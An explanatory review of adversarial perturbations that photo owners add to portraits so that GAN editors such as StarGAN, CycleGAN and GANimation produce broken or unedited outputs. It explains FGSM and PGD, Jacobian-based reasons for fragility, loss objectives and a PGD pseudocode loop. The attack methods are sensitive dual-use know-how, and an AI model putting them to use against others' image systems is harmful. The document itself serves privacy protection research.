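# Adversarial perturbations that disrupt GAN image editing and survive resizing, compression and other transformations

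## How GANs edit photographs and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixel values that causes a neural network to produce a wrong output but makes little or no visible difference to a person. Researchers first studied these changes as a weakness of image classifiers, and since about 2020 some have used them to protect photographs. The photo owner slightly alters a portrait before posting it. If someone else, the editor, later runs software on the portrait without consent, for example to give the face blond hair or another person's features, the result is visibly broken. In much of this research, the editing software is a generative adversarial network (GAN). However, websites and editing programs routinely resize, blur or compress pictures, and many perturbations stop working afterwards.

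### Generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as two networks that compete during training. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training images rather than from G. Training alternates between the two networks. It adjusts D to separate real images from generated ones, and it adjusts G so that D makes more mistakes. Both adjustments refer to one quantity, which D's training raises and G's training lowers:

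E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is the average over many images or random inputs. The first term is high when D assigns real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D assigns generated images a low probability of being real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

A generator of this original kind does not need a photograph. In image translation, which turns an input image into a changed version of it, the generator takes a photograph, sometimes with an instruction, and returns the altered picture. The discriminator helps train this generator but plays no part in editing photographs afterwards, so a perturbation meant to spoil the edit has to affect the generator.

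### Which manipulations start from a photograph

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, divide deepfakes into four types:

- Entire face synthesis generates a new face from noise.
- Facial attribute editing changes features such as hair colour but leaves identity and expression alone.
- Face swapping puts the identity of a source face onto a target picture and keeps the target's pose, expression, lighting and background.
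- Face reenactment animates a face with the pose and expression of another image and keeps its identity.

Entire face synthesis does not take the owner's photo as input, so the owner has no photo to protect. *Anti-Forgery* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) leaves it out for this reason and adds that it raises no privacy or security concern for individuals. That claim is too strong, because the training images may themselves be photographs of real people. An editor can also start from a photograph by searching for the internal code with which a synthesis network reproduces it, and then editing that code. Attribute editing, face swapping and reenactment all start from existing pictures. In a face swap, the owner's photo can be either the source that supplies the identity or the target that receives another person's.

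Five generators recur in the research on protecting photographs.

- StarGAN takes a photo and a label such as "blond hair" or "aged". Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, trained a single generator for all labels, where earlier methods needed a separate one for every ordered pair.
- CycleGAN translates between two collections of images without matching pairs, such as zebras and horses. It has one generator for each direction, and its training penalises any picture that does not return to its original form after a trip there and back.
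- pix2pixHD learns from matched pairs, for instance a map of labelled regions and the street scene that belongs to it, and improves the image quality of the older pix2pix.
- GANimation changes facial expressions, which the editor specifies as "action units", a standard catalogue of facial movements.
- SimSwap swaps faces. A face-recognition network reduces the source face to a vector of numbers, and the generator works this vector into its internal representation of the target picture.

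Much recent face-swapping software uses diffusion models instead of GANs. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to images in increasing amounts. To produce a picture, it starts from noise and removes it over a series of steps, whereas a GAN generator usually produces its output in one pass. A perturbation computed for a single pass through one network is therefore not guaranteed to affect a different network applied many times. According to Li and colleagues, diffusion-based swapping now leads in realism and in preserving identity, so results on StarGAN or SimSwap cover only some of the tools an editor could use today.

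### The perturbation and its budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that they could find the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The photo owner replaces the photo x with x + δ, where the perturbation δ holds one number for each pixel value. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, the size on which StarGAN was developed, has three values per pixel, so the owner has 49,152 numbers to choose.

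The budget, ε, limits the size of these numbers. Most of the research uses the maximum norm and requires ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. Any number of values may change, and usually nearly all do.

Interpreting a budget requires knowing the scale of the pixel values. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while neural networks often use values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of about 6.4 grey levels on the scale from −1 to 1, and twice that, 12.75, on the scale from 0 to 1. Published budgets differ widely even after conversion to the same scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a classifier's output with a budget of one grey level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based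 DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, set their default to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 grey levels. Readers who don't convert the budgets may compare the success rate of a faint change with that of a conspicuous one.

The maximum norm also only roughly measures how visible a perturbation is to people. A change of six grey levels can be easier to notice on smooth skin than in hair. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this norm for most of its work on classifiers and leaves better measures of perceptual similarity to later research.

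### Computing a perturbation: the gradient, FGSM and PGD

To choose δ, the photo owner first needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse in the way the owner intends. L can be the prediction error for a classifier, or, for a generator, the distance between the edit of the protected photo and the edit of the original. The owner then computes the gradient of L with respect to the photo, written ∇L, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which L would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, computes all these rates in one backward pass.

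The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy uses the gradient once:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. This is the best possible choice if L is linear in the pixel values. In a deep network L is only approximately linear, and the gradient at the original photo can be a poor guide to how L changes a few grey levels away.

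Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The clip operation moves any value outside the budget back to its edge and keeps values within the image's valid range. The procedure usually starts from a random point inside the budget. It is called "descent" even though the owner wants L to rise, because raising L is the same as descending on −L. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) uses 20 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.05. A pixel value that moves in the same direction each time reaches the limit within a few steps, and the remaining steps reverse values that first moved in the wrong direction.

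PGD's extra steps can make a large difference. When Ruiz and colleagues perturbed images for a CycleGAN that turns zebras into horses, FGSM spoiled 21% of the outputs by their measure, and PGD with the same budget spoiled all of them. On StarGAN, FGSM was enough to spoil every output, though PGD distorted the pictures far more.

The evidence for using PGD as the default method comes from experiments with classifiers. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five small test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find much better perturbations. This makes PGD a sensible first choice for generators too, but the experiments do not show that it gets as close to the optimum with them.

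### What the photo owner knows

Both methods require the gradient, and computing it requires the generator's internal parameters. The calculations the photo owner can do therefore depend on how much they know about the editor's software.

| Setting | Generator and its parameters | Processing of the photo before it reaches the generator |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known |
| Grey-box | known | unknown |
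| Black-box | unknown | unknown |

In the grey-box setting, which Ruiz and colleagues describe for blurring, the owner may know which published model the editor runs but not whether, or how strongly, the editor blurs the picture first. This is plausible for popular generators whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who posts a holiday photo with no idea who will take it is in the black-box setting. They can compute a perturbation on a substitute generator and hope that it also works on the editor's. Szegedy and colleagues give some reason for this hope, having found that the same perturbation could fool a second classifier trained on a different part of the data, but their finding concerns classifiers, not generators.

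Papers define the black-box setting differently. Ruiz and colleagues still allow submitting chosen inputs to the model and seeing the results, whereas *Anti-Forgery* requires protection to work without any knowledge of the forgery model.

Papers also use conflicting names for the two parties. Research on adversarial examples usually calls whoever adds the perturbation the attacker. Ruiz and colleagues follow this convention, so their "attacker" or "disruptor" is on the photo owner's side, and blurring the photo counts as a "defense" against the disruption. In *Anti-Forgery*, Wang and colleagues use "attacker" for the person who makes the deepfake, and the perturbation is the defense. A "successful defense" can therefore mean opposite outcomes in the two papers. In this report, "photo owner" and "editor" always have the same meaning.

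### From autoencoders to protected photographs

The first attacks on networks that output images targeted autoencoders, which compress an image into a short internal code and rebuild the image from it. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried to alter a picture slightly so that the autoencoder would rebuild it as a different picture, a goal unrelated to privacy. Trying to match the desired output directly only blurred the result, so they altered the input until its internal code resembled that of the desired picture. Even then, changes of the size that fools a classifier left the rebuilt image almost unchanged, and bringing the output closer to the desired picture required a roughly proportional distortion of the input.

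*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) extended such attacks to the VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained with the help of a discriminator. In the paper's image compression scenario, a sender chooses a picture of a kitten and transmits only its code, but the receiver's software rebuilds an image chosen by the attacker, such as a request for money. An attack on the output itself had considerable success, which suggests that the earlier failure depended on the set-up.

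Three papers from 2020 applied adversarial perturbations to image translation, and their claims to be first overlap. Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020), in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, perturbed the inputs to generators used in driving research, and also tried shifting pixels and rotating images slightly. For part of this work they found the pixel changes by fooling a separate image classifier. Because they had already fed perturbed inputs to finished generators, Yeh and colleagues' description of their own attack as the first on image-translation GANs "at inference time", meaning on a finished generator, is not literally true. Yeh and colleagues did add the protective purpose. Motivated by DeepNude, an application that produced fake nude images from photographs of clothed people, they ran PGD on the output of CycleGAN, pix2pix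 and pix2pixHD models trained on portraits. They also found that a small increase in the perturbation budget could change the output abruptly, unlike the steady trade-off that Tabacof and colleagues had seen in autoencoders.

Ruiz and colleagues studied generators such as StarGAN and GANimation, which take an instruction as well as a photo. The photo's owner cannot know which instruction the editor will give. They defined a disruption as successful when it damages the output visibly enough for an observer to notice the alteration and distrust the picture. They found that an ordinary perturbation lost much of its effect when the editor applied a blur the owner had not foreseen.

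By 2022, researchers were concerned about deliberate removal of perturbations as well as blur. MagDR, a method that restores perturbed photographs before editing, had undone the usual kind of perturbation. In *Anti-Forgery*, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a perturbation that could "survive drastic input transformation", look natural and work against several types of face manipulation. The perturbation they propose changes the photo's colours.

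## Why small changes to the input can distort a GAN's output

Experiments leave little doubt that changing an input photo by a few grey levels can ruin a generator's output, but the reasons are less certain. The most general explanation is that the generator behaves roughly linearly for small changes to a given photo and amplifies a few patterns of change far more than others. A narrower explanation is that training makes CycleGAN and similar generators respond to faint signals. Both have experimental support, but neither fully explains why some generators resist perturbations much better than others.

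### The linear approximation

For a small perturbation δ, the edit of the protected photo is approximately

G(x + δ) ≈ G(x) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output value and one column for each input value. Each entry gives the rate at which one output value changes when one input value rises slightly. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image has 196,608 values, so J has about 39 billion entries if the output is the same size.

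Each singular value σ of this matrix links a pattern of change in the input to a pattern of change in the output, both of length one. Adding a small multiple of the input pattern to the photo adds σ times that multiple of the output pattern to the edit. The change is therefore 20 times larger in the output when σ = 20, and a tenth as large when σ = 0.1. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) notes that the largest singular value bounds the sensitivity to small perturbations.

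Because an image has many input values, a perturbation chosen by the photo owner can change a GAN's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose that one output value is the sum of all 196,608 input values, each multiplied by the same weight w. If the owner raises every input value by ε, the output rises by 196,608·w·ε. If each value is instead raised or lowered by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically changes by only √196,608·w·ε, or about 443·w·ε. The aligned perturbation therefore has about 443 times the effect, although each input value changes by the same amount in both cases. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists this argument among the standard explanations of adversarial examples.

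For a real generator, 443 is an upper limit, because fragility depends on more than the number of pixels. An output value that depends only on a neighbourhood of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so its factor is at most 55. Ruining a picture also requires many output values to change together. If a generator returned its input unchanged, its singular values would all equal 1, and no perturbation would do more damage than random signs of the same size. The owner can do more damage than random signs across the whole picture only if the singular values are unequal. If 1,000 of them were equal and the rest were zero, for example, the best perturbation would distort the output at most 14 times as much as random signs typically do.

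The linear approximation also helps explain why PGD does so much better than FGSM. The owner wants to maximise the squared length of Jδ, whose gradient is 2JᵀJδ. This gradient scales the part of δ along each input pattern by σ², so repeated steps favour the patterns with the largest singular values. PGD does this only roughly, because it uses the signs of the gradient and clips the result. FGSM takes only one step, so it could do poorly even on a perfectly linear generator.

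The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the budget grows. Yeh and colleagues saw abrupt changes when they raised the budget slightly, whereas a linear generator's response would grow in proportion to the budget. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so the damage must eventually level off.

### Random noise has little effect

If only a few patterns have high gain, random noise within the same budget should distort the output only slightly. Yeh and colleagues report that image-translation GANs are robust to random noise, but they illustrate this with a single portrait and a CycleGAN that turns smiles into frowns.

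*Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested 16 networks for colourisation, deblurring, denoising, enlargement and translation, including CycleGANs. It allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels and compared the damage to the input with the damage to the output, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of how close two images are. Random noise damaged the output about as much as the input. Perturbations computed from the gradient damaged the output considerably more than the input in every task except denoising.

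According to the paper, the denoising networks resisted the perturbations because they are trained to remove anything that does not belong to the picture. A network is not fragile just because it produces images. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) supports this. Its measured Jacobians show that, on hazy photographs, an image-restoration network was nearly ten times less sensitive than an object detector. Whether a generator amplifies perturbations depends on its task and training.

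### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss penalises the network when it converts a picture to another kind and back without reproducing the original. This penalty is hard to avoid when one kind of picture contains less detail than the other. A street map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, but the network is penalised if it fails to recover both from the map.

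Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They found that the photo-to-map generator stores details of the photo in the map as a faint signal, which the map-to-photo generator uses to reconstruct them. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photo, although the map showed only plain grey there. Increasing the map's local contrast revealed fine variation in areas that had looked uniform.

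They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of three grey levels was enough to cause nearly the largest change they observed. Smooth noise, which varies little between neighbouring pixels, had hardly any effect, so most of the information is in the finest patterns. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

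This result is consistent with the finding that random noise is harmless, because the inputs differ. Chu and colleagues added noise to generated maps, and it erased the faint signal in them. A photograph from a camera has no such signal to erase.

Another experiment by Chu and colleagues is closer to what a photo owner does. They used gradient descent to adjust a map until the generator turned it into an unrelated aerial photograph they had chosen. The adjusted map looked the same as the original. Tabacof and colleagues, by contrast, had needed clearly visible changes to control an autoencoder's output.

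The same paper provides some of the most direct evidence for the linear approximation in a GAN. The researchers pasted a tree into an aerial photograph at two different places and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the rebuilt photograph contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts. Scaling a change up or down scaled its effect almost proportionally. Adding the same change to an entirely different map did not always produce a tree and sometimes caused artefacts, as expected, because J depends on the input.

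### Does training cause the sensitivity?

Chu and colleagues argue that the cycle-consistency loss makes CycleGAN especially vulnerable. During training, one generator converts a picture and a second converts it back. The first learns to add faint signals that control the second's output, and the second learns to respond to them. Each generator learns to do both, because training starts with pictures from both collections. A generator that edits portraits has therefore also learned to restore pictures from faint signals in generated portraits, and a perturbation may exploit that sensitivity.

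The change needed to control the output became smaller as training went on, as this argument predicts. However, the experiment did not include a generator trained without the cycle-consistency loss for comparison, so longer training might have increased the sensitivity for other reasons.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko came closer to testing the cause in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019). They found the hidden signal in CycleGAN and two other translation methods: UNIT, and MUNIT with an added cycle-consistency loss. The signal appeared even when CycleGAN translated between two computer-rendered actors, a task in which no detail has to be lost.

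They also tried two ways of discouraging the signal during training. One adds random noise to the translated picture before it is translated back. The other adds a discriminator that receives a picture and its reconstruction and is trained to identify the reconstruction. The table gives CycleGAN's sensitivity, which sums up how much the reconstruction changes as noise in the translated picture rises from zero to about 25 grey levels.

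| CycleGAN training | Video-game street scenes | Aerial photographs | Rendered actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 446.9 | 251.2 | 6.5 |
| With added noise | 94.2 | 222.2 | 1.1 |
| With extra discriminator | 212.6 | 235.4 | 2.4 |

The large reduction from noise training on street scenes is weak evidence about the cause, because training with noise would make almost any network less sensitive to it. The extra discriminator is stronger evidence because it halves the sensitivity on street scenes without adding noise. On aerial photographs, however, where Chu and colleagues discovered the effect, the two remedies reduce the sensitivity by only 12% and 6%. Bashkirova and colleagues also measured random noise in generated pictures, not PGD perturbations in real photographs. Their results make it more plausible that the cycle-consistency loss is why GANs distort protected portraits, but don't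 establish it.

### Beyond CycleGAN

StarGAN and GANimation also use a form of cycle-consistency loss, so this explanation could apply to them. pix2pixHD doesn't use one, and its matched training pairs let the discriminator see the input together with the output, which should make a hidden signal unnecessary. Yet Ruiz and colleagues used an iterative method to disrupt every pix2pixHD output they tested. Cycle consistency may make a generator more sensitive, but generators can be fragile without it.

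Training with a discriminator may make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared two networks that enlarge images, ESRGAN and RRDB. Both have the same structure, with 351 layers and 16.7 million parameters, but only ESRGAN was trained with a discriminator. With perturbations of at most 8 grey levels, the PSNR between the normal output and the output for the perturbed image fell to 9.57 decibels for ESRGAN and 14.59 for RRDB, so ESRGAN's squared error was about three times as large.

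The paper suggests that GAN training encourages sharp textures, so the network sharpens the perturbation too. Comparing ESRGAN with RRDB doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator, because ESRGAN's training also includes a loss for perceptual similarity. RRDB was hardly robust either, since its result fell short of the 30 decibels above which the paper treats two images as visually identical. GAN training seems to worsen a weakness that other image networks share.

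The training pictures also seem to affect how vulnerable a GAN is. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues found that, of the translation networks, the CycleGAN that turns apples into oranges was the least vulnerable and the one that turns horses into zebras the most, although both had the same structure and training method. They suggest that turning apples into oranges mainly requires recolouring red areas, whereas generators that depend on complex textures give a perturbation more to disrupt. This is a plausible interpretation of the pictures, but they did not test it separately.

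The output often looks broken rather than merely different. *Robust Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chrysos, Kossaifi and Zafeiriou, 2018) gives one possible reason, which is that nothing in the usual generator forces its output to look realistic. The discriminator encourages realism during training, but only for the training inputs, and a perturbed photo may fall outside their range.

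To constrain the output, the researchers also trained the last part of the generator to reconstruct clean pictures. Both the ordinary and the modified generator learned to restore faces with 25% of the pixel values missing. When the researchers removed 50%, the ordinary generator scored 0.664 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and the modified one scored 0.768. This supports the idea that constraining the output helps, but missing pixels are a much cruder disturbance than a perturbation of a few grey levels.

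### Why GANimation resists better

Ruiz and colleagues compared four generator architectures using I-FGSM, which works like PGD without the random starting point. They counted an output as disrupted if its L² difference from the normal edit was at least 0.05. Their pixel scale must run from −1 to 1, because they report a mean absolute difference of 1.134 for StarGAN, which would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger of their two perturbation limits, 0.1, therefore equals 12.75 grey levels for photographs.

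Their L² values behave like mean squared differences, so dividing the square root of each value by the budget gives an estimate of the amplification, shown in the last column. The true amplification may be higher, because not every pixel value has to use the full budget.

| Generator | Budget (scale −1 to 1) | Outputs disrupted | Mean L² difference | Amplification (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
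| StarGAN | 0.05 | 100% | 1.525 | 25 |
| CycleGAN, photo to Monet | 0.05 | 100% | 0.802 | 18 |
| CycleGAN, zebra to horse | 0.05 | 100% | 0.242 | 10 |
| pix2pixHD | 0.05 | 100% | 1.110 | not comparable |
| GANimation | 0.05 | 34.9% | 0.046 | 4.3 |
| GANimation | 0.1 | 93.9% | 0.098 | 3.1 |

pix2pixHD has no comparable amplification figure because its input in this experiment was a map of labels, not a photograph. Among the others, the success rates conceal large differences. StarGAN and both CycleGANs reach 100%, but StarGAN's amplification is about two and a half times that of the zebra-to-horse CycleGAN. GANimation's amplification falls when the budget doubles, so its response grows more slowly than a linear generator's would.

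GANimation's structure offers a possible explanation. Besides a new colour picture c, it produces an attention mask a, which determines how much of c replaces the original photo at each pixel. The output is

y = a·c + (1 − a)·x

Where a is close to 0, the output is almost a copy of the photo. To first order, a perturbation changes the output by

a·(change in c) + (c − x)·(change in a) + (1 − a)·δ

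Damage to the colour picture is visible only where the mask uses that picture. Areas copied from the input contain the perturbation but do not amplify it. The perturbation can also change the mask, which matters most where the new colours differ strongly from the original ones. A mask should therefore reduce the damage but not prevent it entirely, and the results for GANimation fit this prediction.

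Other differences, such as the number of steps, could produce the same results. In a separate experiment with the budget still at 0.05, Ruiz and colleagues disrupted 68.7% of GANimation's outputs after running PGD for 80 steps, compared with 30.4% after 20 steps. GANimation therefore probably appeared resistant partly because PGD had not run for enough steps.

The threshold also makes it harder for distortions of local edits to count as disruptions. GANimation's normal edit differs from the original photo by only 0.0215 on the L² measure, less than half the 0.05 required. If the mask changed only a tenth of the picture, the mean squared difference within that area would have to reach 0.5 for the whole picture to reach 0.05. A badly distorted mouth might therefore not count, even though viewers would notice it.

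The mask explanation is still a conjecture because GANimation and StarGAN also differ in their training and in the edits they make. A direct test would be to run the same GANimation model with its normal mask and with the mask forced fully open, then compare how much the colour picture is damaged in each case. Ruiz and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### Missing measurements

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of the singular values of a GAN that edits photographs, nor a theory that predicts them. Recent work on other networks provides some of the tools. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) defines a restoration method's gain as the length of the change in its output divided by the length of the change in its input, with any random choices held fixed. The worst-case gain is the largest gain for perturbations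 up to a given length. This definition doesn't assume linearity, so it would also suit the perturbation budgets photo owners use.

*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* estimates that the largest singular value of a neural network in the PixelSeal watermarking system averages 1,079 over 100 images, compared with 1 for classical transforms. This estimate doesn't carry over to GANs, because the network has a different kind of output and singular values depend on the output's scale.

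General theory gives reason to expect some fragility. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews proofs that small adversarial perturbations exist with high probability even for certain networks with random weights, because their gradients are large. These proofs do not predict how StarGAN and GANimation will differ. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that researchers who work on reconstructing medical scans still disagree on whether neural networks are less stable than classical methods, which suggests that more measurements may not settle the matter quickly.

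The largest singular value of a photo editor's J can be estimated by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and Jᵀ, which standard software for training networks can do without writing out all 39 billion entries of J. Anyone with the parameters of several generators could repeat the estimate across many portraits and check whether the generators with the largest values are also the easiest to disrupt.

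## Choosing what to disrupt and computing the perturbation

The photo owner first has to choose which loss PGD will raise, because the loss determines how the edit fails. The owner rarely knows the editor's instruction and often doesn't know the generator, so much of the research tries to make one perturbation work for many edits and generators.

### What should go wrong

| Objective | Loss that PGD raises | Intended result |
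|---|---|---|
| Away from the normal edit | ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖² | a visibly broken picture |
| Away from the input | ‖G(x + δ) − x‖² | a visibly broken picture |
| Towards a fixed image r | −‖G(x + δ) − r‖² | a picture the owner has chosen |
| No edit | −‖G(x + δ) − x‖² | a copy of the photo |
| Internal features | ‖Gₗ(x + δ) − Gₗ(x)‖² | wrong values inside the generator |
| Identity | −cos(F(x + δ), F(x)) | a face swap that shows someone else |

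Gₗ is the values in layer l of the generator, and F is a face-recognition network, like SimSwap's, that outputs the identity vector. A minus sign means the owner wants the distance or similarity to shrink.

Ruiz and colleagues compared five objectives on StarGAN. The table gives the mean L² difference between the normal edit and the edit of the protected photo.

| Objective | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD |
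|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a black image | 0.336 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
| Towards a white image | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.666 |
| Towards random noise | 0.409 | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Away from the input | 0.319 | 1.444 | 1.354 |
| Away from the normal edit | 0.335 | 1.574 | 1.480 |

With a single gradient step, the choice of objective hardly affects the score. With many steps, moving the output away from the normal edit scores almost five times as high as moving it towards black. However, the score is the same distance that this objective maximises, so the comparison is biased towards it. A black output would be useless to the editor, but its score would be limited to the distance between the normal edit and a black picture. All five objectives score above 0.05 on average, the threshold at which Ruiz and colleagues count an output as disrupted.

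Pushing the output away from the input works nearly as well, probably because StarGAN's normal edit, G(x), resembles the input. Ruiz and colleagues note that this objective saves one run of the generator, since it doesn't need G(x). The saving is small because PGD runs the generator at every step anyway.

An attack that pushes the output away from the normal edit needs a random start. At the original photo, the output's distance from the normal edit is zero and so is the gradient of that distance, so a method that starts there would never change the photo. PGD already starts randomly, but FGSM and I-FGSM need at least a tiny random change first.

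Ruiz and colleagues also adapted an attack by Kos and colleagues, which targeted an autoencoder's internal code, to each of 11 layers in StarGAN. After ten PGD steps, the mean L² difference in the output ranged from 0.218 to 0.817 depending on the layer, compared with 1.365 when they targeted the output itself. An owner who knows the generator and the edit therefore has little reason to target internal layers, but doing so can be useful when the edit is unknown.

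### A broken picture, a plain colour or no edit

Yeh and colleagues define a "nullifying attack," which makes the generator return something close to the original photo, and a "distorting attack," which makes it return a disfigured picture. They recommend nullifying to owners who want the correct picture to stay in circulation, and distorting to those who want viewers to notice the manipulation.

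An editor might respond to nullifying by running the generator again on its own output. Yeh and colleagues tried this with their smile-to-frown CycleGAN. In the only portrait they show, the smile was still there after four passes, although the image quality had deteriorated.

In *TAFIM* (2021), Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner make the generator return a plain colour. They use white for pSp, which reconstructs faces and mixes their features; blue for SimSwap; and red for StyleCLIP, which edits faces from a text description. The result shows nothing of the person, and its colour reveals which program the editor used.

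Yeh and colleagues got poor results when they used the loss −D(G(x + δ)) to look for a perturbation that would make the discriminator reject the output. The discriminator guides the generator's training, but they explain that the two networks improve together, so a trained discriminator's gradient reflects only the subtle differences that remain between real and generated pictures. That gradient gives PGD little guidance on how to ruin the output.

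They also trained a second discriminator to distinguish smiling from frowning portraits, hoping that its gradient would reverse the edit. The smile stayed, but iridescent patches appeared on the picture. This discriminator scored only the expression, not image quality. Measuring the distance between pictures directly, however, worked on all six models they tested.

The squared distance gave Yeh and colleagues their best results. In their pix2pix example, it prevented a change of hair colour, while the ordinary Euclidean distance did not. This is puzzling, because a distance and its square have gradients that point in the same direction, and PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. The difference may come from the random starting points or the implementation.

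### The basic algorithm

The following loop applies PGD to one photo x and one instruction c. Only the line that computes the loss depends on the objective.

```
δ ← random values between −ε and ε
repeat N times:
    loss ← objective(G(x + δ, c))
    g ← gradient of loss with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    δ ← clip δ to the range from −ε to ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ) − x        # keep pixel values valid
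return x + δ
```

The right number of steps N depends on the budget ε and the step size α. Yeh and colleagues use 100 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.2, so a pixel value needs 40 steps to cross its permitted range.

### When the edit is unknown

A perturbation computed for one instruction may not work for another. Ruiz and colleagues tested two remedies on GANimation. One uses a different instruction at each step and starts again from the first when it reaches the end of the list. The other adds up the losses for all instructions at every step:

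loss = Σ_c ‖G(x + δ, c) − G(x, c)‖²

They ran 80 steps with a budget of 0.05 in two separate experiments, the first to distort the output and the second to prevent the edit. For the second experiment, the last column gives the mean L² distance between input and output; lower is better.

| Perturbation computed for | Outputs disrupted | Mean L² difference | Distance from input when preventing the edit |
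|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong expression | 45.7% | 0.053 | 0.000309 |
| All expressions in turn | 75.6% | 0.075 | 0.0000802 |
| The sum over all expressions | 53.8% | 0.062 | 0.0000167 |
| The correct expression | 68.7% | 0.071 | 0.0000473 |
| No perturbation | – | – | 0.0215 |

Cycling through the expressions disrupted more outputs than optimising for the correct one. PGD therefore cannot have found the best perturbation for the correct expression, because that perturbation would have caused at least as large an average difference as any other within the same budget. Changing the expression at every step may help PGD escape poor solutions, but Ruiz and colleagues did not test this.

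Cycling also takes less computation. Their GANimation model has 80 expression settings, so summing over all of them for 80 steps would take 6,400 gradient computations, while cycling takes 80.

Preventing the edit depends much less on guessing the right expression than distorting the output does. Even a perturbation computed for the wrong expression reduced the distance between input and output by more than 98%. GANimation's attention mask could explain this, because closing it blocks every expression the editor might request. Distorting the output requires damaging the areas that a particular expression changes, and these differ between expressions.

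*LEAT* (2023), short for Latent Ensemble Attack, targets internal features for the same reason. Many generators encode the photo as a compact internal description before applying the instruction. A perturbation that spoils this description should affect every edit, so the owner doesn't have to list the possible instructions. The approach suits StarGAN less well because StarGAN receives the label together with the photo, so the instruction affects every layer.

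### One perturbation for several generators

When the editor might use any of several known generators, the owner can optimize one perturbation against the sum of their losses. Yeh and colleagues did this for four CycleGANs. One perturbation prevented all four edits, but when the goal was to distort the outputs instead, the distortions were weaker than those from perturbations made for a single model. They suggest that preventing the edit gives every generator the same target, the original photo, whereas each generator's output distorts in a different direction, so the required changes to the photo partly cancel.

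Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CMUA-Watermark*, deal with this conflict while computing a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that owners can add to any portrait. CMUA stands for "cross-model universal adversarial". They used only 128 photographs and four generators: StarGAN, AGGAN, AttGAN and HiSD. The procedure works as follows:

1. Run PGD on a batch of photos for one generator, averaging the signs of the gradients across the batch. Changes that help with most faces prevail over those that help with only one.
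2. Blend the result P into the universal pattern W using W ← aW + (1 − a)P, where a determines how much of the old pattern remains.
3. Repeat with the next generator, starting from the new W, and then with further batches.

The step size for each generator needs separate tuning. PGD discards the size of the gradient, so the step size determines how strongly each generator influences the perturbation. Huang, Wang and colleagues automate this tuning with a search that tries combinations of step sizes, records their success rates and uses them to choose better combinations.

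They measured distortion only where the generator normally changes the picture, so that large unchanged areas would not hide damage to a small edit. They also ran the edited pictures through a liveness detector, software that checks whether a camera is viewing a real face. The table gives results for the CelebA portrait collection.

| Generator | Outputs disrupted | Edits passing the liveness check, unprotected | Edits passing the liveness check, protected |
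|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 66.3% | 20.6% |
| AGGAN | 99.9% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| AttGAN | 87.1% | 55.1% | 28.1% |
| HiSD | 99.9% | 63.3% | 3.9% |

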